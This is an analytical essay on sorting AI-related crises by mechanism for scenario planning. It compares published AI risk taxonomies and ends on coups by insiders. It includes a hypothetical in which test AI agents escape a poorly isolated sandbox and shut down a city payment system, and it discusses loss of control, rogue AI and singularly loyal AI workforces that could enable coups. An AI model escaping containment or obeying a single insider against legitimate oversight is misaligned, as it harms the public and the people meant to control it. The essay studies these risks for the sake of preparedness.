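# Classifying AI-related crises by mechanism for scenario planning

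## What it means to sort AI crises by mechanism

An AI-related crisis is an acute disruption that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or sets off, directly or through people's expectations about it, and that demands decisions under time pressure. A loss of office jobs over twenty years would not be a crisis in this sense, but a general strike over those losses would be. Governments, research institutes and AI companies try to prepare for such crises, which vary so much that planners need a way to organize them. They can use a typology, which is a set of classes with stated criteria for sorting cases. The typology here sorts crises by mechanism, the recurring causal process that leads from a trigger (the event that starts the crisis) to an outcome.

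Expectations belong in the definition because people act on what they think AI will do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that comes from people anticipating a technological threshold, perhaps before any system reaches it. If enough workers, voters or generals believe that machines will soon outperform them, a crisis can begin without any new capability. Jedlička supports this with social theory and historical analogy, which make it plausible but don't indicate how often it would happen.

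### Mechanisms in social science

The sociologists Hedström and Swedberg (1998), in *Social mechanisms*, complained that much social theory labels and describes when it should explain. They wanted theorists to look for the processes that generate an observed association between events. If unemployment and riots tend to rise together, for example, a mechanism would explain the correlation by giving the steps that lead from one to the other, such as who loses what, whom they blame, and how they come to act together. Hedström and Swedberg also distinguished mechanisms from the unique chain of events behind a single episode. A mechanism behind coups, for example, would appear in many of them and work by the same logic each time.

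*Mechanisms in the Analysis of Macro-Social Phenomena* (Mayntz, 2003) defines mechanisms more exactly, as recurrent processes that link specified initial conditions to a specific outcome. The process must have intermediate steps, because a cause that produces its effect directly leaves nothing for a mechanism to explain. The steps can follow one another in a line, as when a rumour passes from person to person, or loop back, as in an escalation, where the same parties keep reacting to each other. Inputs and outcomes may vary from case to case, but a different sequence of steps is a different mechanism.

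### The example of a bank run

A bank owes its depositors their money on demand but has tied up much of it in loans and securities that run for years. If some depositors come to believe that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank sells assets in a hurry, often at a loss, to pay them. Other depositors notice, realize that latecomers may get nothing, and withdraw too. Each round of withdrawals strengthens the belief that the bank will fail. This is the standard example of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička uses it to make the point that panic can bring down a bank whose finances gave no reason for it.

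Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender that failed in March 2023, had bad finances. Its announcement of a $1.8 billion loss triggered the run, and Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* places both in the same week. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and the state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The bank had held about $175 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures* (2023), so the first day's withdrawals came to nearly a quarter of its deposits, and two days' withdrawals would have come to 80 percent.

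The causes, actors and harm in this story are easy to confuse with the mechanism, which is the run. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed managers who had neglected basic interest-rate and liquidity risk, a board that failed to oversee them, and supervisors who did not act forcefully enough. It also pointed to the bank's heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. In Mayntz's scheme, these causes are initial conditions, like the dry powder a spark needs to set off an explosion. The actors were the depositors, managers and supervisors. The harm was a closed bank and the fear that others would follow. None of these identifies the process, because a bank whose directors steal the deposits also ends up closed, with the same kinds of people involved, even without a run. The same process recurred with a new trigger when Silicon Valley Bank's failure set off runs on Signature and First Republic (Scott and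 Kortje, *Lender of Last Resort*).

The distinction matters to planners because a remedy for one mechanism may not work on another. Emergency loans can help a bank survive a run, but they do nothing about theft. The Federal Reserve opened a programme on 12 March to limit contagion by lending to eligible banks for up to a year. GAO (2023), the audit office of the US Congress, put the outstanding loans at about $74 billion by 19 April. Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee a rescue. All three failed banks had sought cash from the Federal Reserve, and Scott and Kortje found that this did not prevent any of the collapses.

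"Mechanism" has no agreed definition, and Mayntz cites a survey that found 24 definitions among 21 authors. Planners also have to choose how broad each class should be. A bank run involves positive feedback, and Mayntz says the same of escalating violence between police and demonstrators. Putting both in one class on that basis is defensible but has almost no practical use. If the classes are too narrow, however, every event gets its own class, and planners can't apply what they learn from one event to the next.

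### Four example classes

Four classes serve as the working examples.

In an insider seizure, people who already hold a position in a government, an army or an AI company take illegitimate control. They use their privileged access to gain command, for instance when officials give AI systems work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many subordinates.

Backlash is collective resistance to AI by workers, residents or voters, ranging from lawful protest to violence. A grievance becomes a crisis when people organise around it and the response of employers or police leads more people to join.

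Regulatory fragmentation occurs when AI rules in different jurisdictions diverge until they conflict or prevent a joint response. Each government responds to its own voters and firms and works within its own legal traditions. The differences become harder to reverse as companies and officials adapt to the existing rules.

Interstate conflict is coercion or war between states in which AI is a cause, a prize or a means. It can start with a spiral in which each government sees its rival's progress as a threat and responds with a step that the rival also sees as a threat.

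Writers sometimes call this last class "national conflict", which here means conflict between nations rather than within one. A civil war over AI would count as backlash or insider seizure, depending on how it began.

These classes are only names so far, and by Mayntz's standard a name that merely alludes to an unspecified process explains no more than a correlation does. "Interstate conflict" identifies the parties and "backlash" identifies what people do, but the steps within each class still need to be specified. Jedlička's list of mechanisms likely to shape AI's future is relevant to some of the classes. It includes mobilisation and countermobilisation, along with the divergence of institutions across political systems, and Jedlička expects both to contribute to conflict within and between states. The list has no counterpart for insider seizure. Real crises may also span several classes,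 since Mayntz observes that most of the large events political scientists study involve a chain of different mechanisms. For example, mass layoffs could lead to strikes, a government could take emergency powers to end them, and the people holding those powers could refuse to give them back.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, not a prediction that they will. Scenario planning means testing decisions against several different scenarios. A forecast gives the probability of a defined event by a defined date, such as a 10 percent chance that a certain treaty collapses before 2028. Once the dates have passed, anyone can check a forecaster's record over many forecasts, but scenarios can't be scored this way.

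Scenario planning began with the American strategist Herman Kahn. In the 1950s, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, Kahn wrote out how a nuclear war might start and proceed so that officials could think through decisions no one had faced. Pierre Wack, a planner at the French branch of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it in business. Shell then relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and, according to Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), assumed a predictable world that would continue as before.

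Wack's team built its first four scenarios by combining two uncertainties about the French market: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the state would liberalise its oil regime. The result disappointed the team, and managers could do little with it, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice. The work improved when the planners began to separate what was predetermined from what was still open. Wack's example is a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows that the rain has fallen can say which towns downstream will flood, and roughly on which day.

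For oil, the equivalent of the rain was the position of the exporting countries. Wack's team sorted them by the size of their reserves and by their capacity to spend oil income productively, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. Those with the most oil to sell would therefore have little reason to keep raising output to suit the importers. A sharp rise in prices followed from that logic, whatever the particular events. Its date and size, and how governments would respond, were what planners would now call critical uncertainties, factors that are unknown but matter greatly to the outcome. The most famous case of scenario planning thus used a small typology, which helped because its two criteria were relevant to what the exporters had reason to do.

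In September 1972, Shell's top managers saw a set of scenarios, some of which put the oil disruption in 1975. It came in autumn 1973, with the oil embargo. Shell (2013) claims, four decades later, that its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst. Wack is more guarded, and reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, at most a third of the company's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the method, and neither compares Shell with a firm that had the same analysis of oil supply but no scenarios. A strategy+business article on Wack's legacy reports that most companies also find it hard to base real decisions on the stories they imagine.

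Wack's team at Shell used probabilities where it had them, so this history does not show that scenarios beat forecasts. Harvard Business Review (2013) notes that the Shell style of planning was never really about predicting the future, so whether a scenario got the date right is weak evidence of its worth. The forecasts Wack attacked were mostly single projections built on the assumption that tomorrow would resemble today, not probabilities for defined events. One of his team's 1972 scenarios needed large oil finds in every major province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30 percent chance, but gave the whole set only a very small one. (With three independent provinces, for example, the joint chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 percent.) These estimates helped persuade managers that business as usual was unlikely.

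### What a typology could be used for

A typology of crises could help planners notice what they have left out, choose what to watch, and decide who must respond.

Sorting scenarios by mechanism most naturally helps planners notice omissions. If every scenario in a plan falls into one class, the empty classes stand out. Jedlička makes an objection of this kind to two 2025 accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI erodes human influence over society bit by bit. In both accounts, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse and organised resistance hardly figures. (Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it.) The four example classes have a gap too. In all of them humans do the seizing, resisting, legislating or fighting, which leaves no place for loss of control, where an AI system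 acts against its operators' intent and they cannot readily stop it. But a plain list with the entries "revolt" and "loss of control" would have exposed both gaps just as well, so a typology is useful here only if it reveals omissions that the writer of a list would miss.

To decide what to watch, planners need indicators, which are observable signs that are more likely if a given mechanism is under way than if it is not. Rapid withdrawals suggest a bank run, while an audit would reveal theft by directors. Similarly, an angry crowd outside a data centre suggests backlash, while an order to switch off the logs that record what a powerful AI system does, from someone without the authority to give it, suggests insider seizure. A sign that is equally likely under two mechanisms cannot distinguish between them, even if it is alarming. Classifying crises by process should make indicators easier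 to find, because an observer could in principle look for each step.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it was fairly clear who had to respond. A state regulator closed the bank, a federal agency became its receiver, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve dealt with the danger to other banks. Responsibility for AI crises is less settled. Labour ministries and employers would handle strikes, regulators and trade officials would handle clashing rules, and diplomats and defence ministries would handle a confrontation between states. Insider seizure is harder to assign because the office that would normally take charge may be the one under suspicion, so a plan has to name somebody outside it. Sorting crises by actor would also reveal this problem, perhaps more directly.

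The evidence therefore has to show whether sorting by mechanism serves these uses better than a plain list does, or than sorting by actor, harm or the other criteria in published schemes of AI risk. The strongest evidence would be that planners using such a typology found more omissions, picked more informative signs or assigned responsibility sooner than similar planners without one. Jedlička's paper does not attempt such a test, and Jedlička acknowledges that it does not turn its mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. The comparison must also account for the work of learning the classes and agreeing on where each case belongs, and for the risk that two teams that file the same crisis under different mechanisms will watch for different signs and call different people.

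## Choosing what to sort by

Planners can sort AI crises by who acts, by whether anyone intends harm, by the kind of harm, by its speed, or by mechanism. Researchers have published schemes of each kind, though most sort AI risks, meaning possible harms of any sort, rather than acute crises. For example, these schemes count biased hiring software as a risk, but it would rarely force anyone to make a decision within days. The schemes are still worth comparing because their authors ran into difficulties that a typology of crises will also face.

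### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 people usually divided AI risks by intent, into misuse and accidents, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident happens when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. The division is convenient because the remedies differ. Restricting access and punishing offenders may reduce misuse, while accidents call for more reliable systems whose workings engineers can inspect.

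Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both halves focus attention, and therefore policy, on the last step before the harm. Their example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

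The article therefore adds a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. Suppose that AI helps one state track another's missile submarines. The second state may fear that it is losing the ability to strike back, and so may escalate early in a crisis. No system has malfunctioned, nobody has misused one, and the fighting that follows need not involve AI. A cause is structural if the risk would stay about the same had any one person behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare looking for structural causes to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set it off.

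They offered structure as a way of looking at risks alongside accident and misuse, and it works less well as a third class. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so it belongs in both. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a class for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Negligence also blurs the boundary between accident and misuse. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future), one reader places negligent disasters between the two classes. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Two well-informed readers could therefore classify the same case differently.

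Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use a similar division with one more class. They wrote for a wide audience and sorted catastrophes by source, with suggested remedies for each:

- Malicious use covers people who set out to cause harm. The remedies include better biosecurity and limits on access to the most dangerous models.
- An AI race is a competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems. It calls for safety regulation and international coordination.
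- Organizational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and weak safety culture. Audits and several layers of defence would reduce them.
- Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control. Here the authors mostly propose technical research.

They match these to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes, in that order, so the new class covers danger that comes from the AI system itself. The classes can overlap. The theft of an AI model by criminals appears under organizational risks because poor security allowed it, but whatever the thieves then do with the model would be malicious use. This overlap matters little in an introduction to the subject, whose readers need only remember that several kinds of danger exist, but a planner assigning one team to the theft would have to choose one class.

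### Who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, set out to build a taxonomy with no gaps. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who often draw a "fault tree" that starts from the failure they want to avoid and branches on questions whose answers cover every possibility. Critch and Russell start from harm to society at large that AI technology brings about, and put five questions in order:

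1. Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the class is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, the class is "willful indifference".
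5. Were they mainly state actors? If not, the class is "criminal weaponization", and if so, "state weaponization".

The 2010 "flash crash" illustrates the first class. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted so badly that US shares lost over a trillion dollars within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. No company had planned this or was clearly responsible for it. The class also covers crises that the other five would miss, because those five assume creators whose intentions someone can identify.

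Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy needs more than completeness. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but be worthless. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. A typology of mechanisms should have to meet the same standard. Their own questions are useful for finding interventions because they lead quickly to the people whose behaviour a law or lawsuit would have to change.

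However, the five questions are seriously limited for crisis planning because they all concern the technology's creators, while a crisis often depends on other people. If an army takes over a harmless research prototype and uses it in an attack, a planner would be more interested in the army than in the prototype's creators. Yet the case could count as "bigger than expected", since Critch and Russell include unexpected repurposing of a prototype among their examples of that class.

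*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) focuses on whoever intends to kill rather than on the creators. Critch and Tsimerman wrote it to answer people in policy debates who ask how AI could cause omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The first of its five classes is unintentional omnicide. The other four are intentional omnicide by states, by institutions, by individuals, and by AI itself. A scenario that fits several classes goes into the earliest one on the list.

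Critch and Tsimerman use another rule for cases where the killing goes further than anyone wanted. They borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law, under which someone who tries to kill one person but kills another is still a murderer. If a government starts a war to destroy an enemy and the war kills nearly everyone, the omnicide counts as intentional.

These rules are clear, but they give a single answer only if readers agree on whose intent matters. In the story for omnicide by institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, hoping to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. By then, a government has already attacked another robotics company with military force. A strict reader could trace the intent to kill back to that attack and file the story under states, which come earlier on the list.

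### Kinds of harm

By 2024 there were so many schemes that a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to collect them in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). They were worried that people used the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The 2026 version in the journal *Patterns* contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, sorted in two ways.

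The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each of these also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The team could classify 1,480 of the risks (86 percent) this way. It attributed 42 percent to AI systems and 38 percent to humans, and classified 35 percent as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional. Timing was much less even, with 62 percent after deployment and 13 percent before it. These figures describe the risks that authors have written about. They can't be used to estimate what is likely to happen, because the repository does not record likelihood or severity.

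The domain taxonomy sorts by hazard and harm. It has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, and a risk may belong to more than one. The team placed 1,506 risks here, or 87 percent. It suggests companies use the subdomains as a checklist when reviewing products, and hopes regulators and auditors in different countries will adopt the shared terms.

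The checklist seems useful for finding omissions. The published frameworks covered an average of only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete covered 20. Only 7 percent dealt with risks from several AI systems interacting. An author who had gone through the 24 headings one by one would have noticed such gaps without any theory of mechanisms, which is fairly good evidence that a plain list can compete with a mechanism typology.

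But a list compiled from existing work can also have the same gaps as that work. None of the 24 subdomains is for backlash. The closest, "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", covers a possible cause of backlash but not the backlash itself. Some of the 1,725 entries may well mention unrest, but the headings wouldn't prompt a planner to consider it.

Despite its name, the causal taxonomy doesn't sort by mechanism either. It records who or what started the events, whether they were started on purpose, and at what stage. In Mayntz's terms, these are initial conditions, and the taxonomy omits the steps that lead from them to the harm. Slattery and colleagues observe that most of the taxonomies they reviewed describe risks without explaining them.

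The team also has not formally tested whether independent users would sort new risks in the same way. The AI Incident Database applies both taxonomies to its records, but Simon Mylius generated those classifications automatically. Software can be consistent where people would disagree, so the classifications don't show whether people would agree. The database also describes 23 subdomains, while the 2026 version has 24, so anyone comparing counts over time would need to check that the categories had stayed the same.

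### Speed

Most accounts of existential catastrophe from AI describe a sudden event. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this the decisive view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the single moment at which humanity failed. The paper also describes an accumulative view, in which smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social problems, could build up until they pass a critical threshold.

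In Kasirzadeh's scenario based on this idea, as Jedlička summarises it, manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge. Each weakens the systems that would normally help society recover from the others, until a sequence of events causes an irreversible collapse.

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe is also slow but ends differently. AI systems become more capable than human experts in one domain after another. In the economy, they replace workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated material increasingly shapes what people believe and want. In politics, the state comes to run on AI and no longer needs citizens to take part. Such a state may be very effective, but institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, and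 by then people may have lost the means to change them.

A slow process can still create the conditions for a crisis. Kasirzadeh's scenario develops slowly for most of its length and then quickly. The flash crash followed the same pattern. Share prices fell within minutes, but the move to automated trading had taken years, so whether the crash was sudden or gradual depends on when one considers it to have begun.

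The speed of a crisis determines how long planners have to respond, and whether a committee that meets monthly can help. But speed is a poor basis for choosing the response, because a bank run and a coup can both be over in a weekend and still need different responses.

### Describing a risk on several dimensions

One way to avoid choosing a single basis is to use several at once. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk on seven dimensions:

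- intent: whether someone means the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both are the source
- polarity: whether one agent is at work or several interact
- linearity: whether causes lead straight to the harm or involve feedback and cascades
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
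- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect

Chin applies them to six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Each value on a dimension comes with suitable measures, such as identity checks on customers where misuse is intentional, so a team facing an unfamiliar risk can look up its values and start with the matching measures.

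The dimension of order is particularly relevant to crises. In Chin's example, automation causes mass unemployment, a first-order effect, which leads to political instability, a second-order effect. The other schemes that sort by intent, creator or harm mostly cover only first-order effects.

Six of the dimensions have two values and entity has three, which gives 2⁶ × 3 = 192 possible profiles. That is too many for a set of classes, though it would suit a method that samples scenarios along declared axes. Chin also acknowledges that the ratings are partly a matter of opinion. For gradual loss of control, Chin rates the order as variable in the text but as first-order in the summary table. Chin rates the reach of biological weapons as internal, though a pathogen would mostly kill people who had no part in releasing it.

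The second half of Chin's method comes closer to describing mechanisms. For each risk, Chin models a pathway from a hazard through an event to its consequence, and draws an example as a flowchart. In the biological case, somebody develops a design tool, a malicious actor uses it to make a pathogen, and the release causes a pandemic. Planners can then place a safeguard at each step. The geopolitical pathway is much less detailed. The hazard is an unstable international situation, the event could be anything, and the consequence is war. Chin is probably right that the trigger hardly matters in this case, but then the explanation has to come from the steps by which two governments turn a minor incident into a war, and the pathway omits them.

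### Jedlička's social mechanisms

Jedlička focuses on such social steps and argues against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Jedlička finds a methodological form of this view in the gradual scenarios, which extend current trends and treat people's present attitudes as fixed. Social mechanisms are meant to correct this by identifying points where a seemingly smooth trend could change direction. These mechanisms fall into five families.

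The first is interpretation, which includes self-fulfilling prophecies such as bank runs. If a company cuts jobs because of bad management and the public blames AI, the public's explanation is the one that matters politically. Adopting a theory can also help make it true, as when traders use an economic model and prices begin to follow it.

Interpretation leads to the second family, mobilisation and countermobilisation. People who share a grievance act together once they have a common identity, a goal and a justification. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, from its owners to its suppliers' staff. Opposing them are people who have lost work or autonomy to AI and define themselves against the loyalists. The historical models are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which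 farm workers broke threshing machines. People displaced by AI may be better placed to organise than those workers were, since many are highly skilled professionals.

The third family is path dependence and lock-in, in which early decisions limit later ones because changing course becomes difficult. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Jedlička expects early choices about AI to persist similarly, including which data developers train on and whether they publish their models.

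The fourth is divergence between political systems. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls both deployment and public debate. AI will therefore spread at different speeds and meet different reactions. This makes it less likely that humans everywhere will lose influence in the same way.

The last family comes from social psychology, and its two main mechanisms work against each other. People who form attachments to AI companions may come to defend them. People who feel that AI limits a freedom they value may push back, which psychologists call reactance. Both reactions could strengthen the opposing blocs of the second family.

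Some of these mechanisms are better specified than others by Mayntz's standard. The path from interpretation to mobilisation has recognisable steps, and each side's actions provoke the other. Divergence is more like a result that several processes could produce.

A "social singularity" is a point that the five families may reach together, rather than a sixth family. It occurs when responses to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. Protest or regulatory delay alone would not count. People who fear the breakthrough may then prevent it, making the prophecy self-defeating, or it may come anyway after the warnings have failed. The concept is hard to apply in advance because Jedlička gives no measure of "strong enough" and regards the timing of major upheavals as difficult to predict.

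Jedlička acknowledges that the framework lacks a procedure for building scenarios, and leaves it to later research to specify the conditions under which each mechanism becomes decisive. Until that research is done, a planner can use the five families as prompts but cannot tell from them when to expect mobilisation and when to expect resignation.

### How the gradual accounts could answer

Jedlička argues that resistance makes a smooth decline unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues expect a revolt to fail partly because security forces would be equipped with AI, but they could reply that AI systems might also placate people, who then may not want to revolt at all. Jedlička's own evidence partly supports them. The Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived direct impact, and Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades.

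They could also argue that past resistance depended on leverage. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and revolutions often succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot. If machines do the work and the policing, both kinds of leverage shrink. The Luddites faced a government that still relied on human soldiers, so we can't infer from their case what would happen without such soldiers.

Kasirzadeh could instead reply that showing something could interrupt a second causal path to catastrophe does not refute her claim that the path exists. Unrest might even speed up the process, since riots and repression would add to the economic disruption and loss of trust already in her scenario. Jedlička also notes that Kasirzadeh's other work pays attention to how narratives about AI shape the debate.

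The remaining disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The two sides disagree about how often resistance changes the course of a technology. A few famous revolts cannot settle that question without also looking at cases in which a disruptive technology spread and hardly anyone fought it. For planning purposes, the objection is convincing against a set of scenarios in which nobody resists, but it gives no reason to drop gradual disempowerment from a set that also includes backlash.

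### One event under each scheme

Suppose an AI company tests unreleased AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, by having them attack a simulated computer network. An engineer warns that the simulation is poorly isolated from the internet, but the managers go ahead because a rival is about to launch a product. The agents get out and disable a real system that pays wages and benefits in several cities, and for six days nobody there receives any money. A rumour spreads that the company did it on purpose. Crowds attack its data centres, a harsh police response brings more people onto the streets, and eleven people die in the riots.

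| Scheme | Where the event belongs | What this brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, with competition as a structural cause | Why the managers ignored the warning | How the outage led to riots |
| Critch and Russell | "Willful indifference" if the managers believed the warning, "worse than expected" if not | Who is accountable and what they knew | Rioters, police and everyone else outside the company |
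| Hendrycks and colleagues | Organizational risk, AI race or rogue AI | Remedies that might have prevented the escape | Which of the three classes should take priority, and the riots |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal | AI system, unintentional, before deployment | The danger of testing itself | The managers' part, and the riots |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain | AI pursuing its own goals, possibly also multi-agent risks | The technical failure | The riots, which have no subdomain |
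| Critch and Tsimerman | Outside the scope, since most people survive | That nobody planned to kill when the attack began | Nearly everything else |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Not decisive, at most one harm among many that accumulate | Lasting damage to trust | The events of the six days |
| Chin | An unintentional first-order attack, then non-linear second-order riots | That the riots follow from an earlier effect and feed on themselves | Why people joined |
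| Jedlička | Interpretation, then mobilisation and countermobilisation | The roles of the rumour and the police | How the agents escaped |

Several of these placements are debatable. The MIT domains list "cyberattack" under malicious actors, though nobody at the company was malicious. Gradual disempowerment has no row because nobody could tell from a single riot whether humans were losing influence overall.

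The schemes that explain the escape barely cover the riots, and Jedlička's explains the riots but doesn't cover the escape. Only Chin's dimensions cover both, but they leave out the steps. This is largely because most of the researchers were studying harm from AI systems and could reasonably stop when the harm occurred, whereas a crisis team also has to consider what follows.

Sorted by mechanism, the event is a loss of control (a class that later has to be divided by degree) followed by backlash. Different people have to respond to each part, with engineers stopping the agents and city governments dealing with the crowds. The classification also draws attention to the link between the parts, which is the missing money and the rumour about it. Emergency cash and a quick, credible account of events might prevent the riots even if the agents had not been stopped. A careful planner could have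 found the same link by writing out a timeline, so one example doesn't prove that the typology is needed. The typology also leaves out who is to blame, which Critch and Russell's questions reveal at once.

### A working set of classes

None of the schemes compared here includes all four of insider seizure, backlash, regulatory fragmentation and interstate conflict. The MIT subdomains come close to three of them. "Power centralization" overlaps with insider seizure, but it also covers companies that grow rich lawfully. "Governance failure" is close to regulatory fragmentation, but it concerns rules that are too weak or too slow rather than rules that diverge. "Competitive dynamics" includes races between states, but it is mainly about racing that leads to unsafe systems. Jedlička's families lack insider seizure. The four classes are therefore a working set, and it would be misleading for planners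 to present them to colleagues as an established scheme.

Planners who classify crises mainly by mechanism can still record the actor, intent, harm and speed of each case next to its class, much as Chin does with dimensions. An investigator could then search by actor and an emergency manager by speed. If a case is a chain, like the invented cyberattack, each link should have its own class, because classifying the whole chain by its first or last link would leave out the other links.

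Some single links will still fit two classes. A minister who uses a border crisis to take over an AI company's computers might be defending the country or seizing power. Critch and Tsimerman use a fixed order of precedence for such cases, which would at least help different teams classify them the same way. Their order is a convention, but planners have a reason to put insider seizure first. Treating a genuine emergency as a possible seizure loses some time on checks, while treating a seizure as a genuine emergency could leave the suspects in charge of the response.

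## Seizure of control by insiders

Planners who put insider seizures first in their order of precedence still need to recognise one when it begins. The closest well-studied parallel is the coup, in which soldiers or officials remove a government by illegal means. Political scientists have hundreds of coups to compare, and their work helps identify the points where a plotter depends on other people, which is where AI would matter most.

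### Why an ordinary coup needs many people

A typical coup goes through these steps:

1. A small group of officers or officials agrees to act and quietly recruits others.
2. Units loyal to the group occupy a few important places, such as the palace and the broadcasting station.
3. The group announces that it has taken power.
4. Commanders elsewhere decide whether to join, resist or wait.
5. If few resist, police and civil servants start taking orders from the new rulers.

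As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground can barely tell whether a coup in progress has a chance, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, so an officer joins if he expects the others to.

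Suppose, for illustration, that an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 8 by joining one that fails, loses 1 by resisting one that succeeds, and neither gains nor loses by resisting one that fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected value of joining is *p* − 8(1 − *p*) and that of resisting is −*p*, so the officer should join only if *p* is above 0.8. But *p* depends on how many other officers join. If they all expect each other to stay loyal, none of them will join, even if they all dislike the government. If they all believe the coup has already won, most will go along with it.

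This explains why both sides care so much about television. In Benin in December 2025, armed men announced on the state channel that they had suspended the constitution, but the government regained full control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. When soldiers mutinied in Niger in August 2026, some of the fighting took place near the public broadcaster. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* reports that loyalists won with help from Russian forces, and that state television then showed the arrest of dozens of mutineers live. On Singh's account, undecided soldiers learn from such pictures what everyone else now believes.

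Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups and on a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. In a review of the book, the analyst Mitchell Sutton rated the data highly, whether or not readers accept the theory, but noted that the case studies rest mainly on research in Ghana. The theory may fit some armies better than others. Planners can still be fairly confident in the part that matters to them, which is that a plotter needs many people and any of them may refuse.

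### The steps AI could remove

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if a plotter no longer needed those people. The AI systems it considers would be far more capable than those of 2025, surpassing the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. The paper identifies three things that would make a coup by a tiny group, or even one person, more likely.

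One way insiders could seize control is with an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal", meaning that it obeys the leader of an institution and nobody else. A leader with an army of such machines would not need to recruit anyone or win over undecided commanders. A ministry run by them would have no officials who could refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. Strikers would lose leverage, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

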